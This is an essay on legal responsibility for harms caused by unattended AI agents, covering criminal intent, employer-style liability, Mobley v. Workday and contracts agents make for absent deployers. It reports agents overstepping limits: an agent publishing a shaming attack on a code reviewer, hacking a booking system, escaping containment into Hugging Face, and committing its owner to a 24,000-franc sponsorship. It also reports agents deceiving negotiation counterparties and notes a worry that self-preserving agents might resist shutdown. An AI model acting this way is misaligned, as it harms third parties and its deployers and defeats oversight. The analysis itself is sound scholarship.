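Another deflationist argument, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci set out before criticising it, compares AI to bridges. When a bridge collapses even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, people accept that no one is to blame. They could accept the same of AI, provided that it lowers the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we know what counts as reasonable precaution with AI, which is the hard question. Engineers have agreed standards for bridges, but nobody has had long to develop comparable ones for giving an agent unsupervised access to a bank account. The comparison should become more convincing as standards emerge, and it already shows that an occasional harm with nobody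 to blame is tolerable.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) goes further and welcomes some of the gaps. In a tragic choice, such as which of two patients gets the only ventilator, every option wrongs someone, and the person who decides has to live with it. Handing the decision to a machine could spare people that burden. Unattended agents mostly cause avoidable harm, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, so the argument has little bearing on them.

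The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that designers should take responsibility for what their systems do, even though they may be blameless. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility and bases it on "moral entanglement", a connection to the harm that is close enough to call for a response but does not make the person guilty. We would expect a parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window to apologise and pay for the glass, even if the parent was at work when it happened. Goetze writes about computing professionals, but the idea fits deployers at least as well, since the agent was carrying out a task for them.

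This is the most useful of the replies for a deployer who was away, because it does not depend on what they could have foreseen. But while it tells a decent deployer what to do, it gives victims little power over other deployers. MJ Rathbun's deployer did apologise, but conditionally and anonymously, which falls far short of what Goetze has in mind. When several companies have contributed to an agent, each can also wait for another to take responsibility. And an innocent person can take responsibility in this sense, so doing so can't justify a criminal conviction.

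### The act and the state of mind

A conviction normally requires a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). The act requirement is probably the easier one to meet, because even if the deployer was asleep when the agent caused harm, starting the agent was an act. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *People v. Decina* (1956), holding that a driver could be guilty over deaths he caused during an epileptic seizure because he had chosen to drive knowing he was prone to seizures.

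The state of mind is harder to prove. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, ranks four levels of culpability. People act purposely when they aim at a result and knowingly when they are practically certain of it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have noticed such a risk but did not. A deployer who is surprised by the agent's conduct had neither purpose nor knowledge, and many offences require one or the other. The main federal hacking statute, for example, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Someone who took a foolish risk that an agent would break in has probably not committed that crime.

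In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) think the law has more room to assign blame here than it seems. They call AI systems phantoms because they are "present in effect, absent as subjects of responsibility". In their view, legal intent is what judges and juries infer from conduct, and has never been a description of what goes on inside a mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had signed as a joke, because his words and behaviour had reasonably seemed serious to the buyer. American courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended.

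On this functional account, the question is whether treating an agent's behaviour as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular legal rule. Gervais and Nay propose five factors: how far the agent acts on its own initiative, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky or vulnerable its setting is. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that these are not yet elements of any recognised legal test. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) also defines intentionality by behaviour, including purpose, foresight and commitment over time. It adds that intentionality depends on how developers build a system, which would make an agent's apparent intentions partly the developer's doing.

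The functional account is more convincing for contracts and compensation than for crime. If nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted, it may be sensible to make the company that profits from the agent pay the victim, but it would be strange to call someone a criminal because nobody understands what happened. Gervais and Nay accept that a system might meet the threshold for intent in tort law but not in criminal law, and that an agent's persistence does not transfer a guilty mind to the machine. This limit also weakens the analogy with corporations, because when a company replaces an employee with an agent, there may no longer be anyone whose state of mind a court could attribute to the company.

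### Recklessness and wilful blindness

For crimes, Gervais and Nay instead apply a legal form of tracing by looking at what humans knew when they decided to deploy. A deployer who realises that an agent may cause serious harm and leaves it running in a dangerous setting without adequate safeguards may be reckless, even if they did not foresee the exact harm.

Two experiments support their claim that deployers can know roughly what to expect. In the first, an agent had to build a server program with a login system in a test environment with missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials it often changed its approach and sometimes gave up, but it never switched goals. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and made up budget limits and cost constraints. The negotiation is more relevant because the agents deceived a counterparty without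 being told to, while the server task only shows persistence at something harmless. Both experiments took place in controlled settings, and Claude Code designed, ran and provisionally evaluated them with minimal human steering.

Gervais and Nay infer that, as such evidence accumulates, deployers will find it harder to deny that they knew of the risk. That is plausible for a bank or an AI company, but recklessness depends on what the particular defendant knew, and published experiments show only what a deployer could have known. A hobbyist who has never heard of them may be negligent without being reckless.

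OpenAI's position before the intrusion into Hugging Face differed greatly from a hobbyist's. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, writes that no human directed each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, "but human choices defined the episode". OpenAI had switched off safeguards for a hacking test and relied on containment that failed. Those choices show that OpenAI was aware the agent could be dangerous. The containment counts in OpenAI's favour, since people who disregard a risk do not usually build a barrier against it. However, a prosecutor would also ask how staff interpreted the alarm on 27 June.

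A person who suspects the truth and avoids finding out may be guilty of wilful blindness, which American courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. It could therefore support charges that require more than recklessness. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts may infer guilty awareness if a deployer in a high-risk field declines to run available tests on an opaque system. This seems too generous to prosecutors. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which Gervais and Nay cite, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Skipping a test out of laziness meets neither condition. Telling an agent to stop reporting its disputes comes closer to a deliberate step, but MJ Rathbun's deployer would also have had to believe, before the attack, that something unlawful was probably happening.

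### Two early bots

Prosecutors and police faced this problem a decade ago with much simpler programs. In 2014 the Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a bot called the Random Darknet Shopper a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin. The bot picked items at random from Agora, an online black market, and had them posted to a gallery in St. Gallen, where the artists displayed them. Its purchases included ecstasy pills and a scan of a Hungarian passport. Prosecutors seized the collection in January 2015, after the exhibition had closed. They later returned everything except the ecstasy, which they destroyed, and did not charge the artists.

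The artists chose a market full of drugs, though they did not choose the pills themselves. Under the Swiss Criminal Code, a person who considers a result possible and accepts it acts intentionally, so a Swiss court could well have found intent. An American court applying the Model Penal Code might have found only recklessness. The artists also knowingly kept and exhibited the pills. According to the group, the prosecutor accepted that the public interest in the questions the work raised justified displaying the drugs. That reason concerns the value of the exhibition, so it would not help an ordinary deployer whose agent bought drugs.

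The other bot belonged to Jeffry van der Goot, a programmer in Amsterdam. It assembled random sentences from his old Twitter posts, and in February 2015 it produced what looked like a threat to kill people at an event in the city. Police questioned him, and he took the bot down at their request. He said they considered him responsible because the bot ran under his name and used his words. He does not appear to have faced charges. Prosecutors would have had difficulty showing that he intended the threat or consciously risked it, since a program that shuffles harmless sentences seldom produces a plausible threat.

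Under tracing, the artists would be much more blameworthy than van der Goot, but both cases ended without a conviction or a court ruling on intent. The Dutch police mainly needed the bot to stop, and it did.

### Innocent agents and hired hands

Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through others. Someone who tricks a courier into carrying stolen goods is as guilty as if they had carried the goods themselves, and the courier, whom lawyers call an innocent agent, is not guilty. A deployer who deliberately uses AI to commit fraud is likewise guilty, whether a court treats the AI as an innocent agent or as a tool. But this rule requires the person using the courier or the AI to have a guilty mind.

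*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines crimes involving AI agents where nobody has a guilty mind. The agents in Krook's scenarios hire people through online labour platforms such as Fiverr, or RentAHuman, a site where agents post physical jobs. One real listing offered to pay anyone who would bring a cold Pepsi to a man called David outside a club in Barcelona. In one scenario, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it, using hired workers who each see only an innocent-looking task. The user did not intend the crime, the workers did not know about it, and the agent can't have a guilty mind in law. If the user is anonymous, investigators may not even be able to find out whether they intended it. The chain of tasks would be even harder to reconstruct if a team of agents passed them to one another.

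Krook also considers encouragement. In English law, a person who intentionally encourages a crime can be guilty as an accessory, even if the encouragement is very slight. The Court of Appeal once suggested that it would be enough for a husband to reply "oh goody" when someone tells him they intend to kill his wife. Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." He later entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. Krook thinks a human who had said the same would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The sentencing judge did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable and did not focus on the liability of the company behind it. Chail himself was guilty, so at least one person could be punished.

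### Punishment without a culprit

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), observes that people want to punish someone when they suffer a serious wrong. If a robot causes the harm and no human deserves punishment, that desire has no proper target. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a similar objection to military robots, that nobody would be an appropriate subject of punishment, and credits Sparrow with its fullest version. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note the danger that people will pick a scapegoat. An absent deployer is an easy scapegoat, because being asleep looks bad after the event even if it was reasonable at the time.

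In *"Hard AI Crime": The Deterrence Turn* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor use the term "hard AI crime" for conduct by an AI that would be criminal if a human were responsible for it, but for which no human is at fault. They focus on how to deter such conduct rather than on who deserves punishment. This avoids the search for a guilty mind, but deterrence still requires somebody who can respond to the threat of a penalty. DeBardeleben doubts that an AI system can, because it has no career to lose and does not fear prison. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down, but that does not give it a stake in the outcome when it decides what to do. Developers could perhaps build agents that care about their own survival, but DeBardeleben warns that such agents might hide their mistakes or resist being switched off.

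A legislature could still declare an agent guilty. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, argues that legal responsibility is a human construction that need not match anyone's idea of a "real" agent, and that holding an AI responsible need not excuse the humans behind it. But it is hard to see what declaring an agent guilty would achieve in criminal law. Gervais and Nay object that the agent could not be shamed or deterred, and that its developer or deployer would end up paying any financial penalty.

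The alternative is to create offences that humans can commit without intending the harm. Krook proposes strict criminal liability for users and hired workers when a risk is common knowledge, and offences of intent for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. The second proposal is easier to defend because it punishes a deliberate choice. Strict liability would close the gap by convicting people who may have done nothing wrong. Legislatures use strict liability, but mostly for regulatory offences such as selling spoiled food. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the US Supreme Court refused to drop the requirement of intent for theft. The defendant had taken spent bomb casings from a military range and said he thought they were abandoned.

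Gervais and Nay prefer endangerment offences, which punish people for creating a serious risk whether or not harm follows. The Model Penal Code already contains one, but it covers only dangers of death or serious injury, so it would not apply to someone whose agent empties an inbox or publishes an attack on a stranger. A new offence could cover reckless deployment in fields such as finance and health care. It would apply to deployers whether or not their agents did damage, which is fairer than punishing only the unlucky ones. A legislature would have to define inadequate control, and Gervais and Nay warn that a broad definition could discourage useful work. They want criminal law to remain a last resort and expect civil liability or administrative penalties to be more appropriate in many cases. A hobbyist whose agent deletes a stranger's files might owe the stranger money without having committed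 a crime.

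## Employer-style liability for what an agent does

When a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer, even if the employer chose the driver well, trained him properly and was asleep at the time. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". A similar rule would help people harmed by an unattended agent, because they would not have to prove the deployer did anything wrong. But judges developed the rule for human employees, and some of its conditions make little sense for software.

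### What the rule requires

A claimant has to prove that the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee, that the employee committed a tort, and that it happened within the scope of the employment.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, defines an employee as an agent whose principal (the person the agent acts for) "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the work. Even an unpaid helper can qualify. An independent contractor, such as a roofer, agrees to deliver a result and chooses the methods, so the client is not normally liable for the roofer's carelessness. In borderline cases, courts also ask who supplies the tools, how long the work lasts and whether the worker runs a separate business.

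The employer's liability depends on the employee's. If an employee drives a van carefully and a cyclist swerves into it, the employee has committed no tort and the employer owes nothing.

The limit on scope goes back at least to *Joel v. Morison*, an English case of 1834 about a pedestrian knocked down by a cart. The judge said a master is liable if his servant takes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is "going on a frolic of his own". A driver who stops for a sandwich is on a detour, but one who takes the van to the seaside for a weekend is on a frolic. The Restatement excludes from the scope of employment an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

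### Whether the reasons still hold

Courts and scholars justify holding employers liable mainly by the employer's control, benefit and ability to pay. An employer who will have to pay for accidents has a reason to hire, train and supervise people carefully. A deployer has some of the same powers, such as choosing the agent's instructions, tools and budget, but another company controls the model's training. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents, which act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that nobody can interpret. Software has no job or licence to lose, so the law can encourage care only by putting pressure on the people behind it.

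The argument from benefit applies more easily to AI agents. Someone who gains from work done on their behalf should also bear the losses it causes, whether a clerk or a program does the work. However, the company that charges for the model also benefits, and it may earn more from the agent than a hobbyist who deploys it.

The argument from ability to pay applies only partly to deployers. An employee often can't afford the damages, and a program usually owns nothing, so the victim needs somebody else to sue. But employers tend to be businesses with insurance, whereas many deployers are individuals who may be no richer than the person their agent harmed. All three reasons support making a bank pay for harm its agents cause, but they give much weaker support for making a hobbyist pay when a large company supplied the model.

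### Why the rule does not literally apply

The definition of agency in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires two persons. One agrees that the other will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software is not a legal person and cannot consent. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

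A second problem is that employer-style liability makes the deployer answer only for the agent's torts. A program can't commit a tort because it owes nobody a duty of care.

If courts apply the rule literally, an injured person has to show that the deployer was careless or find another ground for suing. A company could then reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. For example, a company is liable when its clerk carelessly deletes a stranger's records on the job, even if the company itself did nothing wrong. If an agent made the same mistake, the stranger would have to show fault in how the company set up or supervised it.

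An article in Communications of the ACM argues that treating sophisticated programs as legal agents would let courts apply the well-developed law on principals and agents, which would benefit both users and third parties. Gervais and Nay think that courts can attribute an agent's conduct to people without giving the agent any legal status, and that this achieves the practical results expected of legal personhood. They seem to be right, at least about compensation, because a victim can't collect a judgment from a program with no assets.

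### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case on AI and agency concerns hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) recounts that Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, but not the employers.

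Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that Mobley could sue Workday on the theory that it was such an agent. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever its purpose. She reasoned that Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria. By contrast, in her view, a spreadsheet's maker would not be an employer's agent if the employer used the spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and filter out the older ones.

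The alleged agent in the ruling is Workday, a company that can sign a contract, appear in court and pay damages, so Judge Lin did not have to decide whether a program can be an agent. The ruling is easy to misread on this point, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes the court as reasoning that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent.

Mobley's claim also differs from *respondeat superior*, which makes a principal liable for an agent's wrong. Mobley wants to hold the agent itself liable, under a statute that names agents. Chang separates the question of whether Workday is an agent at all from the question of whether it is an employee, the kind of agent for whose torts the employers must answer. Mobley needs to win only on the first. Even a complete victory would not establish that the deployer of an ordinary AI agent is vicariously liable for a deleted database or an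 insulting blog post.

The ruling does help victims more generally. Lin observed that the anti-discrimination statutes do not distinguish between delegating a task to an automated agent and delegating it to a live human. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* quotes her view that an employer cannot "escape liability for discrimination by delegating" functions such as hiring to someone else. Another court could apply the same reasoning to a company that delegates work to software.

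The case has grown since then, but no court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age-discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California law and a disability claim go ahead (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). The disability claim is that the software can treat gaps in someone's employment history as a sign of illness.

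On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group and refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the group, and that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. Chang would look at what recruiters actually do, because if they almost never override a recommendation, the vendor has in effect made the decision.

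Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. The case could still end without a final ruling on agency. HR Dive reports that Workday has also argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position that two federal appeals courts have taken.

### Treating an agent like an employee

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale Law School professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make the best-known argument for extending employer liability to AI agents by analogy. They hold that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. A company that replaced a clerk with an AI agent would therefore not owe less care than before.

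Many legal rules also depend on what a wrongdoer intended, which is the difficulty their title refers to. They propose that a court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Alternatively, the court could ignore intention and apply an objective standard, as courts do in negligence cases when they ask how a reasonable person would have behaved.

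Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of what a human defendant actually thought. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required proof that the speaker understood the effect of his words, partly because a harsher rule would deter people from lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so they see no reason to give it the protection of a subjective test. This part of their argument is convincing, though a deployer who fears liability might still stop a program from publishing harmless material.

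The analogy doesn't settle which legal standard applies to a deployer. Ayres and Balkin allow for negligence, strict liability or the very high standard that applies to trustees, depending on the role the program fills. They are also unclear about whose conduct a court should examine. If the court compares the agent's behaviour with that of a careful human, the deployer is liable whenever the agent falls short, which is effectively *respondeat superior*. If it examines the deployer's behaviour, the victim must still prove that the deployer was careless. In their example of a language model that invents crimes, Ayres and Balkin reject the comparison with a careless journalist and compare the model to a badly designed product.

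Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) uses *respondeat superior* to argue for strict liability. Lior weighs comparisons between AI and products, animals and "electronic persons", but prefers the comparison with an agent. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) argues instead that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs only targeted changes to deal with it.

Whether an agent is compared to a product or an employee affects who pays for the harm it does, because the first comparison directs attention to the developer and the second to the deployer. A packaged assistant that a customer switches on and barely configures is much like a product. An OpenClaw agent with a character file, its own accounts and weeks of notes is more like an employee, because the deployer has done much of the hiring and training.

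### Reading the log

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) looks at how the person and the agent worked together to try to determine which existing rule fits. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act jointly when their plans fit together, they respond to one another, and they know they share an aim. Yao does not think AI agents really share plans with anyone, but they imitate the behaviour well enough that people trust them and check them less.

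The main evidence is the log, a timestamped record of instructions, outputs and tool calls. Yao would have a court examine the particular step that did the harm, and ask four questions about it:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
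4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

If the log contains a goal and a chain connecting it to the agent's step, but the person never authorised that step, Yao treats the agent as an independent contractor. In one of the paper's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman chose only the goal, so Yao would not automatically hold him responsible for the means the agent chose. Liability would tend to fall on whoever built an agent that could make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for approval.

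If no chain connects the goal to the harm, the agent has replaced the goal with another, which Yao calls a "computational frolic". The example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm, although the user never asked for this. In such a case, the user has no liability for the agent, and the developer faces strict liability for a defective design.

The fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked for approval before acting, and does not affect this classification. Asking first is the core of Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent that meets the standard describes any high-risk action and waits for approval. It shows its sources and its uncertainty when it gives advice, checks periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keeps records that nobody can secretly alter. If records are missing, a court can hold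 that against whoever controlled them.

If the deployer is away, the approval step would make the agent stop at two in the morning and wait. That would have protected Heyneman and delayed the agent by a few hours. People can switch such checks off, as many experienced Claude Code users do. Yao would let an informed choice to do so increase the user's share of the fault, but would not treat it as permission for the agent to defame strangers. Yao also concedes that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that people may learn to approve requests without reading them.

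### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Yao applies the framework to MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on Shambaugh after he rejected its code. Any claim would first need a tort, and Shambaugh does not think the post was libellous. The case is still a useful test of the framework if we suppose that it was.

Yao divides the episode into stages. When the deployer told the agent to fix bugs, answer comments and write a blog, it was working as a contractor towards a lawful goal. When it turned a rejection into a personal attack, it moved towards a frolic. When it published the attack without review, the main issue became why the system allowed it to. Yao concludes that the deployer is more likely to be liable if they knowingly let the agent act freely or ignored early signs of trouble, and that the developer may be primarily liable.

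The second stage looks less like a frolic than Yao suggests. The agent's goal was to contribute code to scientific software. Shambaugh was blocking that contribution, and he understood the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which connects the harm to the goal. The agent also had permission to publish and standing orders to deal with disputes without asking. On the first three questions, the attack seems to be an improper way of doing the assigned job.

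Yao's contractor rule would then shift liability towards whoever equipped the agent. For a commercial assistant, that is the company that sells it. With OpenClaw, the deployer did much of this by creating the accounts, setting up the blog and supplying a file with an instruction not to back down. The deployer would therefore be both the client and, in large part, the one who gave the contractor dangerous tools.

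Logs might show how the file came to contain those lines, but the deployer has released none. Yao's rule on missing records would count against the deployer, since OpenClaw ran on a machine they controlled. A court could apply that rule only after someone had identified the deployer.

### Owing less by supervising less

Yao's contractor test would give deployers a legal reason to leave their agents unsupervised. A deployer who writes detailed instructions and reviews each draft controls the agent's methods and so looks like an employer, who is liable for what the agent does. If the deployer instead gives a brief instruction and lets the agent run overnight, they look like a client who has hired a contractor, and clients normally aren't liable.

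Yao partly avoids this by having a deployer who knowingly grants too much autonomy share the fault. That rule would probably cover MJ Rathbun's deployer, who routinely refused to decide. But it requires showing that the deployer was careless, which employer-style liability is meant to make unnecessary.

The Restatement's test is better because it depends on whether the principal has a right to control the work, even if they never use it. One of its comments reads, "A principal's failure to exercise the right of control does not eliminate it." Chang relies on this test in discussing Workday, whose customers cannot see how its software reaches its recommendations but can still reconfigure it, overrule it or end the contract.

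Most deployers have at least as much right to control an agent as an employer has to control an employee. They can rewrite its instructions, take away its tools or shut it down at any time, and the agent has no contractual right to choose its own methods. It also lacks the other signs of a contractor. A roofer has a business, other customers and perhaps insurance, and the client escapes liability partly because the victim can sue the roofer. An agent has no business to sue, and it normally works with accounts and tools that the deployer supplied.

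Yao would treat the developer like the roofer. This is reasonable for Meta's Muse, which a large company runs as a service, but it fits poorly for a free program that a stranger downloads and modifies. Chang similarly argues that when an employer downloads and runs an open model, the publisher has not agreed to act on the employer's behalf, and the employer is liable.

A person can have the right to control an agent without being able to control it in practice. Summer Yue was entitled to stop her agent from deleting emails but could not do it from her phone. *Respondeat superior* has never excused an employer for lacking that ability, since an employer in a distant office cannot take the wheel from a driver. If the analogy holds, being asleep while an agent runs does not excuse its deployer either.

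### Whether software can go on a frolic

A driver on a frolic has stopped working for his employer and started doing something for himself. An agent has no private purposes of this kind, such as visiting a friend or settling a grudge. Ayres and Balkin describe programs that act on behalf of human beings and have no intentions of their own, which suggests the same conclusion. If an agent has no private purposes, it cannot leave its deployer's business to pursue them, and what Yao calls a "computational frolic" is a malfunction.

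An auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, angry about a disciplinary warning, published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. If an AI agent with the same access published the same file, Morrisons could not argue that the agent had a personal vendetta. Companies might then be liable more often for agents than for staff, which goes further than Ayres and Balkin's principle that replacing a human with an AI should not lower the duty.

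Some American courts already put less weight on the employee's purpose. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of the drydock that held it, and the ship slid off its supports. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but the court made the government pay because accidents of that general kind are characteristic of keeping a crew. The same test could work for agents. Making things up, escalating a dispute and exceeding an assignment are typical failures of current models, so those who run agents would be liable for the harm these failures cause. The rule might not cover a failure quite unlike the known ones.

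A rule modelled on *Bushey* would also change the result for Andrew, who is hard to blame when his agent hacked the gym's booking system. He would have to compensate the gym for any loss, because using improper shortcuts is a characteristic risk of agents that pursue a goal. Making him pay without fault is harsh, but so is leaving the loss with the gym, which had no part in deciding to use an agent.

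An agent comes closest to a real frolic when it follows a stranger's orders, as some did in *Agents of Chaos*, because it may then serve no purpose of its deployer. In employment law, an employer that borrows a worker may be liable for what the worker does if it controlled the work. By analogy, the stranger should pay, but victims will seldom find him. A court might still hold the deployer liable under the *Bushey* test, since obeying strangers is a known weakness of agents.

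The law on animals does not use a test of purpose. An owner can have to pay when a dog bites the postman, even if the owner never wanted it to. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, propose sorting AI systems much as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, by the risk they pose and whether anyone is accountable for them. A low-risk chatbot with a clear owner is a Pomeranian, and the owner remains responsible for its mistakes. A dangerous system under human control is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. Wolves, which medieval communities killed, are dangerous systems with no accountable owner, so an employer-style rule would have no one to hold liable for them.

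## Contracts an agent makes while its owner is away

Employer-style rules deal with injuries, such as a cyclist's broken leg. An agent can also make promises on its deployer's behalf, and contract law has separate rules for whether the deployer must keep them. Those rules depend less on how careful the deployer was than on what the deployer authorised and what the other party could reasonably believe.

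### The Davos sponsorship

One night in January 2026, while Sebastian Heyneman slept, his AI agent tried to negotiate a speaking slot at Davos for him or, failing that, coffee with people he wanted to meet. Heyneman runs a tiny startup in San Francisco, and the agent ran on a service called Tasklet. It looked up people connected with the World Economic Forum and sent them text messages. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it succeeded, but only by agreeing to a sponsorship that cost 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which went against Heyneman's instructions. The New York Times reported the incident in March, and The Star's *AI agents* (2026) reproduces the article.

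Heyneman told the organisers that he could not pay, and they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The newspaper does not describe that sum as a settlement of the sponsorship and mentions no lawsuit, so it is unclear whether he owed the 24,000 francs.

### What Heyneman had authorised

Under American agency law, an agent's contract binds the principal if the agent had actual or apparent authority, or if the principal later ratified the contract. The Restatement treats software as an instrument rather than an agent, so a court would have to apply these rules by analogy. Swiss law might govern this deal, but there too an unauthorised contract binds the principal only if the principal ratifies it.

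Actual authority comes from what the principal communicates to the agent. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a deployer can give an AI agent express authority through commands, settings and permission switches, and implied authority by repeatedly letting it do a kind of task without intervening. Implied authority can also come from the nature of the task. Heyneman's request clearly covered contacting strangers and proposing dates, but it is much harder to read as covering the sponsorship. Yao argues that a general request for a slot or meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment.

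The wording of the instructions could matter, however. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, says in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. That explanation favors his company, but it also matters legally. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, so a principal who gives unclear instructions bears the risk of a reasonable misreading. Software may not have beliefs, but a court could ask how a sensible human assistant would have read the same message. Most assistants would probably have waited until morning before committing a tiny company to $31,000.

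### What the businessman could believe

Apparent authority protects third parties who deal with an agent. It exists if a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief comes from something the principal said or did. Third parties usually cannot see the agent's instructions, so without this rule a principal could escape any bad bargain by producing a private note that forbade it.

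An assurance from Heyneman's agent that it could sign for the company would not be enough, because the businessman's belief that it had this authority has to come from Heyneman's conduct. Heyneman had let the agent send messages for him, which might suggest that it could arrange a meeting. Whether this also suggested that it could spend $31,000 depends on facts the newspaper does not give, such as how the agent introduced itself and whether speakers at such events usually pay for sponsorships. The businessman would have had more reason to check the agent's authority if he knew he was negotiating with a bot whose owner was asleep.

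He may instead have thought he was writing to Heyneman himself, just as Usman, the keyboard buyer, thought he was writing to Matt Robb. Contract law generally holds people to what their words reasonably convey, which is why the seller in *Lucy v. Zehmer* had to sell the farm. A court might treat messages that Heyneman let the agent send in his name as his own words. An agent that hides that it is software may therefore make its deployer easier to bind to a contract.

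A business that uses an agent to deal with customers will find it harder to deny that the agent had authority to act for it. Frankfurt Kurnit expects customers to argue that whatever such an agent tells them comes from the company. A Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's incorrect statements about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal based liability on negligent misrepresentation rather than contract, but the customer's reasonable reliance on the chatbot also mattered there.

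If the agent had neither kind of authority, the businessman would be worse off than if he had dealt with a human assistant. A human who signs a contract on someone's behalf implicitly promises that he has authority to do so, and the other side can sue him if he doesn't. Because nobody can sue a program, the businessman would need a claim against Heyneman or Tasklet, and would probably have to prove carelessness.

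### The morning after

A deployer who discovers an unauthorised contract can ratify it, which makes it binding as though the agent had had authority all along. The deployer can ratify by saying so or, as Frankfurt Kurnit notes, by knowingly accepting the benefits. The deployer must ratify the whole transaction or none of it, so if Heyneman had given a speech that he knew came with the sponsorship, he would probably have owed the full 24,000 francs.

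Under the Restatement, a principal can also ratify a contract by failing to object, if the silence justifies a reasonable assumption of consent. Suppose the organisers had emailed a confirmation at breakfast, and Heyneman had read it and said nothing for two weeks while they printed his company's logo on the programme. A court could well find that he had ratified the deal. It could also prevent him from denying the agent's authority, since he knew what the organisers believed and let them spend money because of it. The hours he spent asleep would not count as consent, because he could not object to a contract he did not know about. Nor would a deployer ratify the contract by spending those two weeks unconscious in hospital, though it may still bind them through apparent authority.

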